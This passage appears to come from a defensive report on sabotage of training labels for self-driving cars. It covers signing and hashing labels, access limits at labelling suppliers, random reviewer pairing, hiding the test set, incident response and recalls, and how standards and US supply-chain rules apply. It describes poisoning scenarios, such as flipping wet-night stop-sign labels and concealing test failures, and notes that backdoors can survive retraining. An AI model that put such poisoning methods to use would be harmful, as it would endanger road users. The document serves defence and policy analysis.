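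Dahme recommends digital signatures designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers, because training data may stay in use for a decade or more. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the NSA, CISA and FBI wrote with agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, also recommends them. Quantum resistance is probably the least urgent part of the design for dealing with someone who is mislabelling stop signs today.

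### What a signature cannot show

A valid signature proves who signed a record and that nobody has changed it since. If an annotator labels a stop sign "speed limit" and then signs the label, every later signature check will succeed.

Dahme lists a compromised labelling supplier among the possible attackers. A dishonest supplier could sign its false labels before delivering them, so Dahme's conclusion that cryptographic records are the only reliable defence is too strong. Dahme also says that hashes of the label files catch label flipping, but they do so only if someone made the hash before the flip. NSA, CISA and FBI warn that a related technique, attaching signed information to media files, cannot establish whether the content is true.

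Earlier signatures reveal more kinds of tampering:

| Tampering | Annotator signs on saving | Supplier signs on delivery | Developer signs on receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator enters a false label | Not revealed | Not revealed | Not revealed |
| Administrator edits the supplier's database | Revealed | Not revealed | Not revealed |
| Someone edits the files after the supplier signs them | Revealed | Revealed | Not revealed |
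| Someone edits the developer's copy | Revealed | Revealed | Revealed |

The guidance recommends signing the data when it arrives. It also recommends signing the original version and having each person who changes it sign their change, which would cover the earlier stages too.

An annotator's signature protects against an administrator only if the administrator cannot use the annotator's key. Many suppliers would find it hard to manage separate keys for a large temporary workforce. If their software signs on everyone's behalf, whoever controls that software can sign anything. An easier alternative is to send the developer a hash of each label as soon as the annotator saves it. A million hashes take up 32 megabytes, and any label that the supplier later changes will no longer match its hash.

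Signed edits would also expose an administrator who spread 800 deletions thinly across all the annotators. The log would list all 800 under the administrator's key and show that each one removed a stop sign label from a wet night scene.

### Limiting access at the supplier

Annotators need to see only the frames assigned to them and do not need to search the archive. The developer can keep the weather tags in its own system so that nobody at the supplier can query the database for wet nights. Staff who maintain the database do not need permission to change labels, and bulk changes can require a second person's approval. Annotators can still see rain in a picture, but an administrator could no longer change the labels on all the wet-night frames with one command.

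The annotator and the reviewer should be different people, and software should pair them at random for each label. Suppose an annotator mislabels 20 signs, reviewers check a tenth of all labels, and one of the ten reviewers is an accomplice. On average, two of the wrong labels will be reviewed. If the accomplice always reviews this annotator's work, both will pass. With random pairing, the chance that both go to the accomplice is one in a hundred.

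The developer should also hide which footage will go into the test set. In the earlier example, a saboteur flipped 60 of the 100 wet-night test labels, and the corrupted model failed on all 40 that were still correct. Someone who knew which clips were for testing could flip all 100 and hide those failures. Mixing test clips into ordinary batches under neutral file names makes them harder to identify, though a supplier may guess which they are if they come with stricter instructions or higher pay. Having someone else label the test set is safer.

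Limits on subcontracting matter because a supplier's controls do not cover work it passes to another company. A contract can require the developer's approval for each subcontractor and a record of which company made each label, and it can give the developer the right to inspect logs. Sherman recommends a "Know Your Supplier" approach, in which an organisation checks that its vendors and partners have suitable protections. NSA, CISA and FBI suggest asking data providers to certify formally that their data contains no known compromised material. A supplier that has not discovered its saboteur could honestly sign such a certificate, so the certificate is useful mainly for assigning responsibility if compromised data is found later.

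### Responding to a suspected attack

The developer first has to preserve the evidence and stop the damage from spreading. It suspends deliveries from the supplier, cancels access keys, and copies the labels, logs and instructions before anyone corrects them. An administrator may be responsible, so the request for the supplier's database should go to senior management. Training runs that use the suspect labels should stop, and vehicles may need temporary limits on the weather they can drive in.

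How quickly a model's performance changes is a poor test for mislabelling. The guidance suggests that abrupt changes point to an attack and slow ones to data drift, where the world gradually comes to differ from the training data. But a saboteur can introduce wrong labels slowly over many deliveries, and an honest change to the labelling instructions can cause a sudden drop in performance.

Tracing then has to go back from the wrong labels to the people and tools that made them, and forward to every model that used them. Suppose an auto-labeller learned from the 600 false stop-sign labels and then labelled 10 million new objects, with the same share of wet-night stop signs as the original data. The new data would include 10,000 of these signs, and the auto-labeller may have mislabelled all of them. If it did, correcting only the original 600 would leave 94 per cent of the wrong labels in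 place.

People who have not seen the old labels should relabel the affected slice and a sample of other work from the same source. Next, the developer retrains the auto-labeller and replaces the labels it produced before retraining the driving model. Starting from model weights that predate the bad labels is safer than correcting the faulty model with extra training, because Gu and colleagues found that a backdoor can survive retraining. The developer can then test the repair on independently labelled stop signs from wet nights.

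The developer should consider a recall without waiting for proof of sabotage. Under American law, a manufacturer must report a safety defect to NHTSA within five working days of determining that one exists. The test is the risk to safety, so a car that misses stop signs is equally defective whether the supplier was careless or an annotator was bribed. A software update can be the remedy, as in Waymo's school bus recall.

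### Standards and laws

Binding vehicle rules mostly govern the finished product and the manufacturer's procedures, so they apply to labels only indirectly, if at all. The documents that cover labels or poisoning in more detail are largely voluntary.

| Document | Provision closest to a corrupted label | Does it bind carmakers? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of datasets, including their annotation | No |
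| UL 4600 | An acceptably low rate of mislabelled data | No |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity duties shared with suppliers | No, unless a contract requires it |
| UN Regulation 155 | Management of cyber risks from suppliers | Yes, in countries that apply it |
| UN rules on automated driving (2026) | Safety management, testing and monitoring | Once in force, in countries that apply them |
| EU AI Act | Labelling, outside suppliers and data poisoning | Not directly, for cars |
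| NIST's taxonomy of attacks | Poisoning by attackers who control labels | No |
| NSA, CISA and FBI | Poisoning and data from third parties | No |

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, mainly covers errors and weaknesses in AI systems rather than deliberate attacks. ISO/SAE 21434, the industry's cybersecurity standard, covers suppliers but has no specific provisions on training labels. It does require an analysis of what attackers might target, which could include a developer's label database.

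UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity management a condition of vehicle approval in the EU, Japan and elsewhere, but not in the United States. Manufacturers must show how they manage risks from suppliers. The regulation's list of threats includes staff who abuse their access to servers, but not false labels or poisoned training data.

The UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving on 24 June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes common safety requirements and a shared method of validation. The regulations take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). One is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and the other is a broader technical regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the second,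 listing a safety management system; virtual, track and road tests; a documented safety case; and monitoring after release. The summary does not mention labels, labelling suppliers or poisoning. A safety case that omitted the source of the test labels would have an obvious gap, but it is not yet clear whether assessors will ask where the labels came from.

The EU AI Act comes closest to addressing compromised labelling suppliers, but it largely exempts cars. For high-risk systems, Article 10 covers annotation and labelling, Article 15 mentions data poisoning, and Article 25 requires written agreements with certain outside suppliers. Under Article 2, these duties do not apply directly to vehicles because vehicles fall under separate EU approval law, but the European Commission must take the requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules on AI.

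NIST, the American standards institute, has a taxonomy that distinguishes attackers who can choose the labels of poisoned examples from those who cannot. It gives developers a shared vocabulary but imposes no duties. The guidance from the NSA, CISA and the FBI is more practical, and includes an instruction to abort training and audit the database if the database's certificate fails a check. But it mentions labelling only in passing, and most of its detailed examples concern data from the web.

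### Whether American vehicle rules reach foreign labelling

The United States restricts Chinese and Russian software in connected vehicles. Since 17 March 2026, newly supplied software for automated driving or vehicle communication may not come from companies tied to either country unless the Commerce Department has authorised it (DLA Piper, *Connected vehicles rule takes effect*, 2026). Manufacturers must file a declaration at least 60 days before they first import or sell each model year.

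The rule probably does not cover labelling. Its text, in eCFR's *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025), defines the restricted software as components that a vehicle system's main processor runs and that directly enable these functions. Labels stay in the developer's data centre and do not run in a car. The definitions and prohibitions do not mention labels or training data, so on a plain reading an American developer could train its own model on labels from a Chinese supplier.

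A stricter reading can be argued for, because the prohibition covers a Chinese or Russian company's involvement in creating software at several stages, including development, and the trained model runs in the car. *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025), the explanation that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published with the rule, adds that one prohibited subcomponent, however small, brings a whole automated driving suite under the prohibition. But that passage concerns software code, and the bureau left cloud infrastructure out of the rule, which suggests a focus on what is inside the vehicle. A company in doubt can request an advisory opinion.

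Even under the stricter reading, the rule would not cover most overseas labelling. It names only China and Russia and excludes vehicles above 10,000 pounds. Its automated driving provisions apply only to systems that can perform the entire driving task, which excludes ordinary driver assistance. A supplier does not fall under the rule solely because some of its workers are Chinese or Russian citizens.

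Manufacturers must record the author, time, component and supplier of each proprietary software addition. A similar requirement for labels would give investigators much of the information they need to trace a bad label.

### The dispute over overseas workers

The best argument for banning suppliers in certain countries is that their governments can compel them to cooperate. BIS argues that Chinese and Russian law allows this, and that Russian companies may have to conceal such requests. A state could then act through a supplier's management, which controls the administrators, the logs and possibly the signing keys. BIS refused to treat compliance with ISO/SAE 21434 as sufficient protection by itself. It was concerned about stolen data and remote control of vehicles, so applying its argument to false labels extends it. Its concern about data also applies to labelling, because the supplier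 receives detailed footage of foreign streets.

A ban does not protect against a bribed annotator, a careless reviewer or a stolen password in a permitted country. It can also be hard to enforce when work passes through layers of subcontractors or workers hide their location with a VPN, as some of Scale's banned contractors reportedly did. Excluding suppliers may also leave the developer with too few suppliers to divide the work safely. Sherman's supplier checks are one alternative. The American rule also allows exceptions, and the bureau expects that outside audits, extra reporting and controls on company governance may make some otherwise prohibited transactions acceptable.

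The argument about compulsion supports narrow limits on companies that a hostile government can secretly direct, but it is a much weaker reason to avoid labellers in Kenya, India or the Philippines. Splitting footage at random and checking labels independently protect against a corrupt supplier in any country. A developer worried about one jurisdiction can at least keep suppliers from that jurisdiction away from the test set.

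*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, covers a Senate inquiry into overseas staff who provide remote assistance, not labelling. It found that, of seven companies, only Waymo used remote assistants abroad. These workers made up half of its remote assistance workforce and needed a local driving licence, but not an American one. Messages between them and the cars took an average of 250 milliseconds each way, compared with 150 for staff in the United States.

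Such delays do not matter to an annotator working on recorded footage. The report also objects that overseas workers may not know American road rules and that foreign law may govern their employer, and these objections are more relevant to annotation. Training and tests can address the first without a ban. Workers in the United States also make mistakes, as when an assistant in Michigan misinformed a Waymo car about a school bus.
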